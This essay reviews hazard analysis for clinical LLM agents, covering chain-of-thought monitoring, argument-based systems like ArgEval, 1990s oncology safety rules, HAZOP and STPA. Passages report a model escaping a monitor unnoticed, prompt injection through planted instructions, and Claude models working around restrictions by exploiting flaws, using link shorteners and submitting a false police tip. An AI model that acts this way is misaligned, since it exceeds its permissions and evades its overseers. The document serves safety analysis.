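The last result comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards off. The model refused to try to escape in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

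OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang, Low and colleagues, helps explain why. Models that are better at predicting text, a skill improved by the first stage of training, can do more without writing it down. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. In March OpenAI had found that this control fell over the later stages of training, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

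Developers may be able to slow this down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly and still give the wrong grounds for it. For example, an agent's argument for gentamicin lets a reader predict that it will recommend gentamicin, even if a note by another doctor was the real cause of the recommendation.

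The more ordinary danger with a clinical agent is that it overlooks something. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking why a model gave an answer and asking what steps it took or which topics it considered. Whether the agent considered the kidneys is a question of the second kind, and a monitor can look for the word in the agent's written reasoning. But the word's absence is weaker evidence of an oversight the more the model can do without writing. The log of tool calls gives firmer evidence on one point, since an agent that never opened the drug chart can't have used what was in it. If the agent did open the chart, the log doesn't show whether the contents affected its answer.

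A hospital may not even be able to read the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw text, and Anthropic omitted the reasoning by default for some models. A doctor who reads such a summary is one step further from whatever produced the order.

### Letting the model argue and a program decide

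In another approach, the LLM only proposes arguments, and a separate program combines them into a verdict by a fixed procedure, as CAPSULE did. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that judges whether a claim is true. The LLM writes arguments for and against the claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The program uses a formula to compute the claim's final strength and accepts the claim if the result is at least 0.5, as *MArgE* (2025) explains. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) adds a web page where users can see and dispute the arguments.

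Researchers have tried several versions of this in medicine. In ArgMed-Agents, a 2024 system summarised in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), several LLM agents conduct a clinical discussion using standard patterns of argument. The system records which arguments conflict, and a symbolic solver looks for a coherent set that supports a decision. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (2025) instead uses a decision tree built from a medical protocol. The LLM extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record, and the tree assigns a category such as low-risk chest pain. The LLM may then suggest what to do next, but that suggestion has no more of a derivation than any other LLM output.

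The closest successor to CAPSULE is ArgEval, which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, tested on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It does most of its work before it sees a patient:

1. An LLM reads four clinical guidelines and lists the treatments they mention.
2. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, along with the conditions under which each argument applies.
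3. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It turns the conditions into a form that a program can check, such as a score below 50 on a standard scale of how well the patient can function.

For each patient, the LLM extracts the relevant facts from the case description. Ordinary software then removes every argument whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and computes a score for each treatment from the arguments that remain.

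The formula first combines the supporting arguments. Two of them, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, give 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5) = 0.9. It combines the opposing arguments in the same way and then moves the treatment's starting score up or down:

If support is greater: score = start + (1 − start) × (support − opposition)  
If opposition is greater: score = start − start × (opposition − support)

The gentamicin case from the first section illustrates this. Suppose the arguments for giving gentamicin are that the bacteria are sensitive to it (0.8) and that the last kidney test was normal (0.5). The argument against it is that the patient is on cisplatin. All the strengths here are invented.

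| Cisplatin argument | Starting score | Support | Opposition | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Present, strength 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Present, strength 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Present, strength 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

A doctor can follow every step and see what a change would do. But the formula has no equivalent of the −− sign. Even the strongest possible opposing argument lowers gentamicin's score only to 0.45, and would lower it only to 0.81 if the LLM had given the drug a high starting score. Dejl and colleagues found that ArgEval did particularly badly when the LLM set the starting scores, probably for this reason. Here too, a prohibition has to be handled separately from the weighing of arguments.

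### How well ArgEval did

Dejl and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented patients, who differed in age, fitness, tumour location, a genetic marker and sex. For each patient, an algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The table gives the share of scores that matched these labels for two LLMs. The middle row shows results for a version of the earlier system by Freedman and colleagues, which writes new arguments for every patient.

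| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New arguments for each patient, best version | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The best version of ArgEval was about as good as the LLM alone and used far less computation. But it is hard to know in advance which version is best. The settings that gave 88.2 percent with one LLM gave 70.1 percent with the other, and Dejl and colleagues chose the best versions using the same patients they tested on. The scoring was also lenient. Scores from 0.5 upwards matched "recommended", scores up to 0.5 matched "not recommended", and scores from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe", so a program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would have matched all the labels. The researchers therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments,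 and the best version of ArgEval did well on that too.

ArgEval's main attraction, more than its accuracy, is that oncologists can inspect and correct its arguments. It writes them in advance, so an oncologist can read them before the system advises on anyone, and any correction applies to every later patient who meets the argument's conditions. In a case study, objections raised over a single patient substantially improved the overall results. With an LLM on its own, a doctor can talk it out of one answer and find the same mistake in the next conversation. ArgEval does have a separate set of arguments for each treatment, so a correction that concerns several treatments may have to go into each set, as it did in PROforma.

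Dejl and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction, and they are faithful to the calculation. But the arguments and their strengths still come from an LLM, which outputs a number when prompted to rate an argument. A doctor can check the argument against the guideline passages and change the number, but can't find out why it was 0.8 and not 0.6. An LLM also supplies the facts about the patient. If it overlooks the cisplatin in the record, the software removes the argument about kidney damage, gentamicin scores 0.95, and the explanation is still faithful to the calculation.

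### Options that nobody listed

An expert system could at least list the options it was choosing between. MYCIN had 120 organisms, and every PROforma decision had a set of candidates. The closure condition relied on such a list, because without it a program can't check whether further arguments would change its choice.

An LLM agent treating an infection might order gentamicin, order another drug, ask for a test, write to the pharmacist or wait until morning. Nobody has listed all the options, and each can lead to many others. Calling gentamicin the best option therefore has no definite meaning, because it doesn't specify what gentamicin is better than. Suppose the LLM proposes only gentamicin and amikacin, a related drug that can also damage the kidneys. A hybrid could weigh every argument about the two correctly and still recommend one of them when a drug that is easier on the kidneys was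 available. More arguments about those two drugs would not reveal the missing option.

ArgEval avoids the problem by returning to a fixed list of treatments. The LLM found 179 treatments in four guidelines, and Dejl and colleagues kept the nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned. An oncologist confirmed that these included the most common single treatments. But two of the guidelines date from 2014 and 2018, so a treatment that came into use after 2018 could appear in at most two, and the rule would exclude it however good it was. Leaving out combinations also gives the system far fewer options than doctors have, since they often treat glioblastoma with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. Nine treatments allow 511 different selections, even without counting differences in dose or order.

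A hospital could do something similar for an agent's most consequential actions. The agent could search the record and suggest anything, but it could order only from a fixed list of drugs, and a program could compare the arguments for every drug on that list. PROforma's mandatory information would carry over easily, because the tool log shows whether the agent has looked up the kidney test and the current drugs. This arrangement would make closure meaningful again for the order itself, but it would do little about an agent that never places an order and leaves the infection untreated.

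## How did the oncology projects find hazards and write safety rules?

Somebody has to write prohibitions separately if they are to stay out of the weighing of arguments. In the RED project, Peter Hammond of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund did this with several colleagues, one from a clinical oncology unit in Oxford. Before programming OaSiS, their prototype decision support system for cancer treatment, they reviewed how such treatment can harm patients.

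### Forty protocols and a narrow margin

Like ONCOCIN, OaSiS was meant to help doctors follow clinical trial protocols. Hammond and colleagues wrote that a single clinic could have up to 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each, or up to 2,000 pages in total. OaSiS was a shell, a general program that could run any protocol its developers managed to represent. In *OaSiS*, Hammond (1994) describes a highly graphical interface on top of a program in Prolog, a language in which programmers write facts and if-then rules.

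Chemotherapy also damages healthy tissue, especially the bone marrow and the lining of the gut. A patient whose marrow stops making white blood cells can die of an infection, and one who runs short of platelets can bleed to death. The most effective dose against the tumour is usually not far below a life-threatening one. Some damage depends on the total dose over many months. Bleomycin can scar the lungs in this way and adriamycin can weaken the heart, so a normal daily dose can be too much for a patient who has already received a lot of the drug. The danger also depends on how a drug is given, and patients had died after receiving a wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the spinal fluid.

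More and more doctors were giving these drugs, and treatment was moving from outpatient clinics into patients' homes. Hammond and colleagues thought software could make treatment more consistent, but neglecting its hazards could cancel much of the benefit. They did not cover machines that deliver treatment, such as radiotherapy equipment, or the risks to staff who handle the drugs.

### From instructions to generic rules

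The team read many protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. Its fuller account, *Safety and Decision Support in Oncology* (1994), also cites the *British National Formulary* and a compendium of drug data sheets.

Protocols contain many specific precautions. Patients get extra fluid before chemotherapy because vomiting will dehydrate them, folinic acid to limit the harm methotrexate does to their bone marrow, and antibiotics because suppressed marrow leaves them open to infection. In each case, a necessary treatment has a dangerous effect, and another action helps to avoid it. The team wrote this pattern down as a generic rule, with blanks for the treatment, the effect and the remedy. A program can fill in the blanks from a database of drug effects. Hammond and colleagues had room to publish four such rules in detail.

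| Purpose | Generic rule, in plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counteract a harmful effect | If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, take an action that helps to avoid the effect and is compatible with the plan | Folinic acid limits the bone marrow damage from methotrexate |
| Warn of incorrect execution | If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect when someone carries it out wrongly, give a warning | Piroxantrone, a cancer drug, needs a slow infusion because of the risk of seizures |
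| Avoid aggravating a toxic effect | Do not add an action that makes a necessary treatment's hazardous effect worse or more likely, if there is an alternative | Avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately after it |
| Avoid reducing efficacy | Do not add an action that weakens a necessary treatment, if the action is unnecessary or has an alternative | Aspirin makes interferon alfa-2a less effective, and indomethacin does not |

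The last rule counts as a safety rule because a cancer treatment that stops working is itself dangerous. The rules depend heavily on specific knowledge, as the warnings show. General advice to handle drugs carefully would not tell staff that they must shake a suspension of medroxyprogesterone acetate well before use but must not shake GM-CSF, a drug that stimulates the bone marrow.

### The gentamicin rule in full

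The third rule covers the case in which an infection system recommended gentamicin for a patient on cisplatin. The program has to establish all five of the rule's conditions.

| Condition | In this case |
|---|---|
| The plan needs treatment B | The protocol includes cisplatin |
| B has effect E | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| E may be hazardous | Kidney damage can be serious or fatal |
| Action A makes E worse or more likely | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys |
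| There is an alternative to A that does not have effect E | Another antibiotic is easier on the kidneys |
| **Conclusion:** do not do A during B | **Do not give gentamicin during cisplatin treatment** |

Unlike an ordinary rule, the generic rule doesn't require anyone to think of this pair of drugs in advance. One person can record that cisplatin damages the kidneys and another, years later, that gentamicin does, and the program will apply the rule to the pair. If five chemotherapy drugs and ten other drugs damage the kidneys, separate prohibitions would take 50 rules, one for each pair, whereas the generic rule needs 15 facts about kidney damage and a list of substitutes.

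The fifth condition weakens the rule by requiring an alternative drug. If the bacteria resist every other antibiotic, the rule doesn't apply and the system gives no warning about gentamicin. Giving gentamicin may be the right decision, since the infection could kill the patient first, but this is also when a doctor most needs a reminder about the kidneys. The rule also assumes that the doctor will keep the cisplatin and replace the other drug, although a doctor might prefer to postpone the cisplatin until the infection has cleared. Finally, the rule treats an effect as either potentially hazardous or not, regardless of the dose or how severe the damage would be.

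### Checking the doctor's changes

OaSiS worked out a treatment from the protocol, and the doctor could then change it. Hammond and colleagues used the third and fourth rules as integrity constraints to check those changes. The term comes from databases, where an integrity constraint is a condition that the stored data must always satisfy. For example, a bank's database might reject any withdrawal that would take a savings account below zero. In OaSiS, the database held the treatment decisions that the doctor and the program had agreed on.

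Unlike an ordinary if-then rule, a constraint adds no conclusions and can only reject. In the gentamicin case the check would go like this:

1. OaSiS proposes the treatment for the next cycle, which includes cisplatin.
2. The doctor adds gentamicin for an infection.
3. Before storing the change, the program looks for a way to fill the blanks in the rule that makes all five conditions true.
4. It finds one, rejects the change, and the doctor needs a safer alternative.

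This result stays the same however many arguments favour gentamicin, which the argument tables in the group's other work could not guarantee. Hammond and colleagues did not explain what would happen if the doctor insisted. In 1990 Fox had asked that a skilled supervisor be able to override the system where practical, and a constraint that nobody can override conflicts with that whenever the constraint is wrong.

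### Time, obligation and permission

The first version of these checks used an extended form of Horn clauses, the if-then statements on which Prolog is based. A Horn clause has one or more conditions and a single conclusion. Hammond and colleagues considered this a reasonable start but soon found it too limited.

One limit of the generic rules was how they handled time. Doctors should avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards, but the generic rule applies only during treatment. A program that applied it literally would accept a prescription for gentamicin on the morning after the infusion, when the kidneys are still vulnerable. The order of treatments can also matter. Doctors give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells.

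Obligation was a harder problem. Suppose a protocol requires a kidney test before each dose of cisplatin, and a programmer writes "if cisplatin is due, then there is a kidney test". The inference engine would add the test to the database as though the laboratory had done it. But the protocol means that somebody ought to do the test, and they might not. A required test that hasn't been done is the hazard, so the program must be able to represent both "the test is obligatory" and "there has been no test" without treating them as a contradiction.

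The team therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators that qualify a statement. The illustrations in the last column are invented.

| Operator | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| [RECO]a | Action a can be recommended | Gentamicin suits this infection |
| [SAFE]a | Action a is safe | Extra fluid before cisplatin is safe for this patient |
| [AUTH]a | Action a is authorised | The clinic may start the next cycle |
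| [OBLG]f | f is obligatory | Somebody must test the kidneys before cisplatin |
| [PREF](a,b) | Action a is preferred to action b | An antibiotic that spares the kidneys is preferred to gentamicin |
| [t1,t2]f | f happens or is true from t1 to t2 | The cisplatin infusion runs from 9:00 to 11:00 |

A program with separate operators can represent gentamicin as a good treatment for the infection but unsafe for this patient. A designer could then require that an action be both recommended and safe before the program authorises it.

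The logic's statements are interpreted using possible worlds, or states of affairs. Each action turns the present world into another, and a relation connects the present world to the permissible ones. In logics of this kind, something is obligatory if it holds in every permissible world. Someone could still give a patient cisplatin without a kidney test, but the resulting world isn't permissible, so a program can recognise it as a violation.

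Hammond and colleagues could translate statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary logic by turning the content of the operator into extra terms. A programmer can write, for example, that gentamicin is unsafe for a given patient between two given dates. These four kinds of statement therefore did not need a new logic, and the operators mainly offered a simple and uniform notation for them. Statements about obligation and preference generally have no such translation.

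The operators also don't determine which actions are safe. Someone still has to supply the facts about kidneys and drugs, and the meaning of "safe" remained unsettled for years. In *Safety Logics*, Bell and Huang (1998) described their work as the beginning of an analysis of common-sense reasoning about safety. They started with absolute safety, then moved on to weaker kinds.

Neither approach suited protocol instructions that forbid a reason for an action rather than the action itself. For example, doctors were not to treat a raised level of bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood, as a reason to reduce the dose of etoposide, but they could presumably reduce it for other reasons. A constraint on the dose would also block those legitimate reductions. Hammond and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how best to handle such cases. The argument systems had a suitable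 mechanism, because a program that stores the grounds for each decision can reject one argument for a lower dose and keep the others.

### HAZOP and the four risk levels

A protocol covers the dangers that its writers knew about and thought worth mentioning, but probably not what can go wrong in the software. Fox and Thomson proposed looking for software hazards with HAZOP, a guide-word method that the chemical company ICI had pioneered. Lihou (1990) describes its use in the chemical, offshore and water industries. *Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP* (Chudleigh, 1993) reports a case study from a collaboration between two engineering organisations and the Human Genetics Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council.

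Fox and Thomson wanted every clinical decision support project to begin with a limited HAZOP to assign the application to one of four levels. They called the levels tentative and offered them as a basis for discussion.

| Level | What could go wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The advice could cause significant, avoidable harm | The system recommends gentamicin to a patient on cisplatin |
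| 2 | The advice is harmless, but the system could miss something that needs attention | It adjusts a dose correctly and overlooks a separate heart condition |
| 3 | The system neither causes nor misses a hazard, but could fail to anticipate one | It does not tell the patient's family doctor about a new drug |
| 4 | No identifiable effect on illness or death, even with misuse | It prints the clinic's opening hours |

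At levels 1 to 3, the developers would carry out a comprehensive HAZOP. Each hazard they found created an obligation, which they had to discharge through the design, and they had to test explicitly that they had done so. Here is how this might look for one step, in which the program obtains the latest kidney test before it recommends cisplatin:

| Guide word | Hazard | Obligation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
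| No | Nobody has tested the kidneys | Recommend no cisplatin without a recent result | Delete the result from an invented patient's record |
| Late | A bad result arrives after the recommendation | Check the recommendation again whenever a result arrives | Enter a bad result an hour later |
| Other than | The result belongs to another patient | Compare the identity on the result with the record | Send a result with the wrong name on it |

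An oncologist writing a trial protocol would probably include the first hazard. The other two come from how the software gets its data, and the guide words help a team think of them.

In this scheme, developers can use the generic rules to discharge obligations. If a HAZOP identifies ordering gentamicin for a patient on cisplatin as a hazard, the developers can add the constraint and then try to place that order for an invented patient. They should try again for the day after the infusion, when the literal version of the rule would fail. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it turns a general worry about drug combinations into a specific test that the software passes or fails.

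The four levels are less convincing. Fox and Thomson wanted the effort to match the risk, but the levels depend on how the software contributes to harm, not on how likely or severe the harm is. If the system overlooks an infection in a patient with almost no white blood cells, the patient can die within days, yet this hazard belongs to level 2. Levels 1 to 3 also lead to the same list of measures, so only the boundary between levels 3 and 4 has practical consequences. If the team overlooks a hazard in the limited HAZOP at the start, when it knows least about the system, it can assign the project to the wrong side of that boundary and skip the full HAZOP that might have revealed the mistake.

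### Hazards that nobody wrote down

According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, a later project on cancer protocols planned to use the generic rules, under the name "safety axioms", to deal with unforeseeable hazards. The rules can only partly do this, because they catch a combination that nobody foresaw only if somebody has recorded what each drug does. If nobody knows that a new antibiotic damages the kidneys, the fourth condition of the gentamicin rule fails and the program accepts the order.

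Most of what the team recorded was probably known already. Of the 14 examples that Hammond and colleagues printed under their four rules, 7 cite the same chemotherapy handbook. Copying a handbook into a program helps busy doctors, who forget what they have read, but it reveals few new dangers. Trial protocols are a particularly incomplete source, because one purpose of a trial is to find out how safe a treatment is. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues had already pointed out in *ONCOCIN*, their 1981 paper on the system of that name, that protocols can't spell out every treatment problem and that physicians have to use their judgement for the rest.

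A HAZOP can find more hazards, but only those the team can imagine. The guide word "late" prompts people to ask about a delayed blood count, but they won't learn that a delayed result might overwrite a newer one unless someone on the team knows how the laboratory system stores its data. The team also can't be sure that it has found every hazard, because meeting all 60 obligations on its list is no evidence that the list is complete. Fox and Thomson accepted that people would use systems in unforeseen situations even if the developers had followed every recommended step, so they also proposed checks during operation.

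Use in a real clinic would have been the best way to find out what the reviewers had missed. In 1994, Hammond and colleagues expected OaSiS to have a preliminary field evaluation in an oncology clinic soon. In *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*, Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) still called it a prototype. By then they were reusing its safety knowledge to help write the safety clauses of new trial protocols.

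No results from the clinic seem to have been published, so we don't know how many harmful orders the constraints would have stopped or how many reasonable ones they would have blocked. They could have blocked many reasonable orders, because almost every side effect of chemotherapy is potentially hazardous. Hammond and colleagues were already concerned that highly trained clinicians might find automatically generated safety advice patronising.

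## Can hazards be found in the same way for an LLM agent?

Hammond's group relied on written protocols for its generic rules, but HAZOP's guide words don't require such protocols. HAZOP began in chemical plants, which contain no if-then rules, and a team there needs to know what flows through each pipe and what each vessel is for. A team can examine an LLM agent in much the same way, by looking at the tools it can call, the data that goes in and out of each tool, and the task its operator gives it.

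### Guide words for tool calls

Suppose an oncology clinic sets up an agent to deal with outpatients on chemotherapy who report feeling unwell. The agent has four tools, which let it read a patient's record, order a test, order an antibiotic and message the patient. An oncologist is responsible for the patients and can look up everything the agent has done. The work is dangerous because a fever may be the only early sign of an infection that could kill one of these patients within days.

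A HAZOP team would apply guide words to each tool in turn. Two of the guide words below appear here for the first time. "Part of" means something is missing, and "as well as" means something extra is present.

| Tool call | Guide word | Hazard | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | No | The agent orders an antibiotic without opening the drug chart | Accept no order until the agent has opened the current chart |
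| Read the record | Part of | The tool cuts off a long record, and the cisplatin infusion is in the missing part | Return the whole drug list or an error |
| Order a test | Late | A patient reports a fever on Friday evening, and the agent books a blood count for Monday | Alert the doctor on call to every report of a fever |
| Order an antibiotic | More | The ordering system responds slowly, the agent tries again, and the patient gets two courses | Reject a second order for the same drug |
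| Order an antibiotic | Other than | The agent orders gentamicin for a patient on cisplatin | Check every order against the kidney rule |
| Message the patient | As well as | The message contains another patient's result | Give the agent access to one patient's record at a time |

The team can write these rows without knowing how the LLM works, but it needs someone who knows the clinic's software, because only that person can say whether the record tool cuts off long records. The tests also look much like those of the 1990s. For example, the clinic can make the ordering system respond slowly for an invented patient and count the courses that reach the pharmacy.

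The table doesn't show which hazard to deal with first. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* (Harrison, Maple and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of harm depends partly on whether someone can still avoid or limit it. By that measure, the duplicate order is probably a smaller risk than the late blood count. A pharmacist is likely to notice two identical orders, but Friday's message may go unread until Monday.

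Severity matters just as much in counting an LLM's errors. Suppose the agent's summaries of patients' records get the family doctor's name wrong in 1 case out of 50 and leave out cisplatin in 1 out of 2,000. The overall error rate is about 2.05 percent. Eliminating the cisplatin omissions, which are the dangerous error, would reduce it only to 2 percent, while halving the number of wrong names would reduce it to 1.05 percent. For a clinical agent's error count to be useful, clinicians who know what the next person would do with the text therefore need to grade the severity of each error.

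Harrison and colleagues relied on a team of technologists and health informaticians to identify hazards from the intended use of each kind of digital health product. A clinic could do this for the agent without access to the model. However, the study did not test whether the approach finds more hazards than other methods. Harrison and colleagues also complain that the industry does not openly document how its products affect patient safety, which makes it hard to check a list of hazards against what happens in practice.

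### When is a control action unsafe?

HAZOP looks for deviations in one step at a time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks at how the parts of a system control each other, people included. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
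2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction, or control action, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the clinic, the oncologist controls the agent, which controls part of the patient's treatment. The agent's feedback is test results and the patient's messages, and the oncologist's feedback is the log of tool calls.

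Leveson also defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). The list of hazards then contains only states that the system should never be in. A reported fever that nobody is acting on is a hazard in this sense, but an infection isn't, because no design of the agent could prevent every infection.

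The third stage asks the same four questions about every control action. Here are some answers for the antibiotic order:

| When is it unsafe? | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give the order | The patient has a fever, and the agent waits for a laboratory result |
| The agent gives the order | The patient is on cisplatin, and the drug is gentamicin |
| The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | Treatment starts before anyone takes the blood sample that would identify the bacteria |
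| The order lasts too long or stops too soon | The course continues after the laboratory reports that the bacteria are resistant |

The first row covers an agent that never places an order, a failure that a fixed list of permitted drugs can't prevent. It also shows how a safeguard can create a hazard. One obligation in the HAZOP table is to accept no order until the agent has opened the drug chart. If the record system is down on Friday night, this rule leaves a patient with a fever without an antibiotic, so the team has to add a fallback, such as an automatic call to the doctor on duty.

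In the fourth stage, the team examines what information the controller had. According to Dobbe, Leveson holds that accidents often occur when a controller's model of a process doesn't match the process itself. Suppose another hospital gave the patient cisplatin yesterday and the clinic's record doesn't show it yet. The agent relies on that record and orders gentamicin. Every component has worked as intended, and the remedy is better feedback between the hospitals.

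Dobbe's example is a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The car's automated system could not identify a truck crossing its path, but the American investigators also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Engineers who analysed only the vision software would have missed the second problem.

If the chart did show the cisplatin and the agent ordered gentamicin anyway, an engineer using STPA can record that the model failed to use the information, but usually can't find out why. With an expert system, the engineer could go on to look for the missing rule. The team can still identify the unsafe order without the agent's internal rules and put a check between the agent and the pharmacy, but it may never be able to correct the cause.

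### What published analyses have found

The published analysis closest to the clinic's case is in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which considers a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. In the paper's example, a user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent, and it is supposed to list events, move meetings and send emails.

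Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by starting with the people affected and asking what each of them values. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value timely notice, so a leak and a late email both count as losses. The agent must therefore leave private information out of its emails unless the user has authorised sharing it, and must promptly tell all the other attendees about any change.

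Doshi and colleagues then described the agent's tools in Alloy, a formal language that lets a program search a design for violations. The program quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data, but it found none after restrictions were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The search covered only sequences up to a limited length and assumed that the privacy labels on the data were correct. They had not yet built the software that would apply the restrictions to a real agent.

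One of the stricter policies they mention would block every email after the agent has listed the events. That would prevent the leak, but the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so it could no longer email anyone to say that it had moved their meeting. A team that considered only privacy might have thought this policy safe.

Frontier models have much broader tasks. Mylius applied STPA to an LLM agent that does research inside an AI company, starting from an existing list of 18 hazards. The analysis followed one of them and examined four unsafe control actions in detail, including a delay by the staff who can shut the agent down. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but no second team looked for hazards without STPA, so the study can't show how many such a team would have missed. Mylius also found workshops, discussions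 and expert forecasts in AI companies' safety frameworks, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

The best evidence of what STPA can yield comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google estimated that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

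*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. It identifies eight hazards and inverts them to get constraints. One constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is reasonable but hard to test. The clinic can remove the drug chart from an invented patient's record and see whether an order goes through, but no comparable test shows that oversight matches everything a model can do. The constraint is vague because the system is so broad that nobody can say exactly what it will do.

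STPA takes a lot of labour, and Mylius suggests that LLMs could do a larger share of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM tool of this kind to find out what could go wrong with it. The controllers include the LLM, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The paper derives 29 principles from the analysis and ties each to a point in the code. Of these, 21 shape the hazard analysis that the tool writes, and 8 govern the system around it. A clinic that used an LLM to look for its agent's hazards would need similar precautions. If the tool and the agent ran on the same model, they might also overlook the same things.

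### Where the lists run out

A HAZOP of a treatment protocol follows steps that were fixed in advance, whereas the agent chooses its own. With four tools, there are 65,536 possible sequences of eight calls, even ignoring what the agent writes in them, and nobody can examine them all. A team could still examine the 16 ordered pairs of tools. This would catch leaks like the one in the calendar example, since a leak needs only one tool that reads and one that sends, but it could easily miss hazards that depend on longer sequences.

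An LLM can also produce different outputs for the same record. The hazards stay the same, because gentamicin is dangerous for a patient on cisplatin however rarely the agent orders it, but the tests have to change. Fox and Thomson wanted an explicit test for each obligation, but an agent that passes once may fail the next time with an identical patient. A single test is more informative when ordinary software carries out the obligation, such as an ordering system that rejects the drug.

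The vendor may also replace the model without telling the clinic. The tools stay the same, so most of the table still applies, but any estimate of how often the agent places a dangerous order describes the old model. The new model may use a tool in ways that the old one did not. The clinic can ask the vendor for a version that will not change, record the version with every order and repeat the tests after each change.

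The hazards so far have all been accidents, but someone could also deliberately hide an instruction to the agent in the letters, scanned documents and messages from outside the clinic that a patient's record contains. OaSiS could not have acted on such an instruction, but an LLM receives the clinic's instructions and the record as one stream of text and may follow either. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents. A HAZOP team can enter this hazard under "other than", because the record contains something other than clinical information. The team can't reliably estimate its probability, because an attacker can adapt to the defences and may need to succeed only once.

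### Hazards found after the event

Some agents work round a restriction when it stops them from finishing a task. This is awkward for hazard analysis, because adding a safeguard can then lead to a new kind of unsafe action. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken:

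- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It described most of them as "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of the term: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works round a restriction instead of stopping.

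The shortened links show the difficulty most clearly. A HAZOP team would have put the fetch tool's limits into its description of the system, and the description would have been wrong. Similarly, if the ordering system refuses gentamicin, the chemotherapy agent could message the patient to go to another hospital and ask for it by name. The clinic would not have thought of the message tool as a way to obtain drugs. The team therefore has to treat each refusal as a further step in the design and ask what the agent could do next with the tools it still has.

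The false tip in Fortune's title had a simpler cause. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as part of an automated exercise. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a message suggesting that it might have information about the case.

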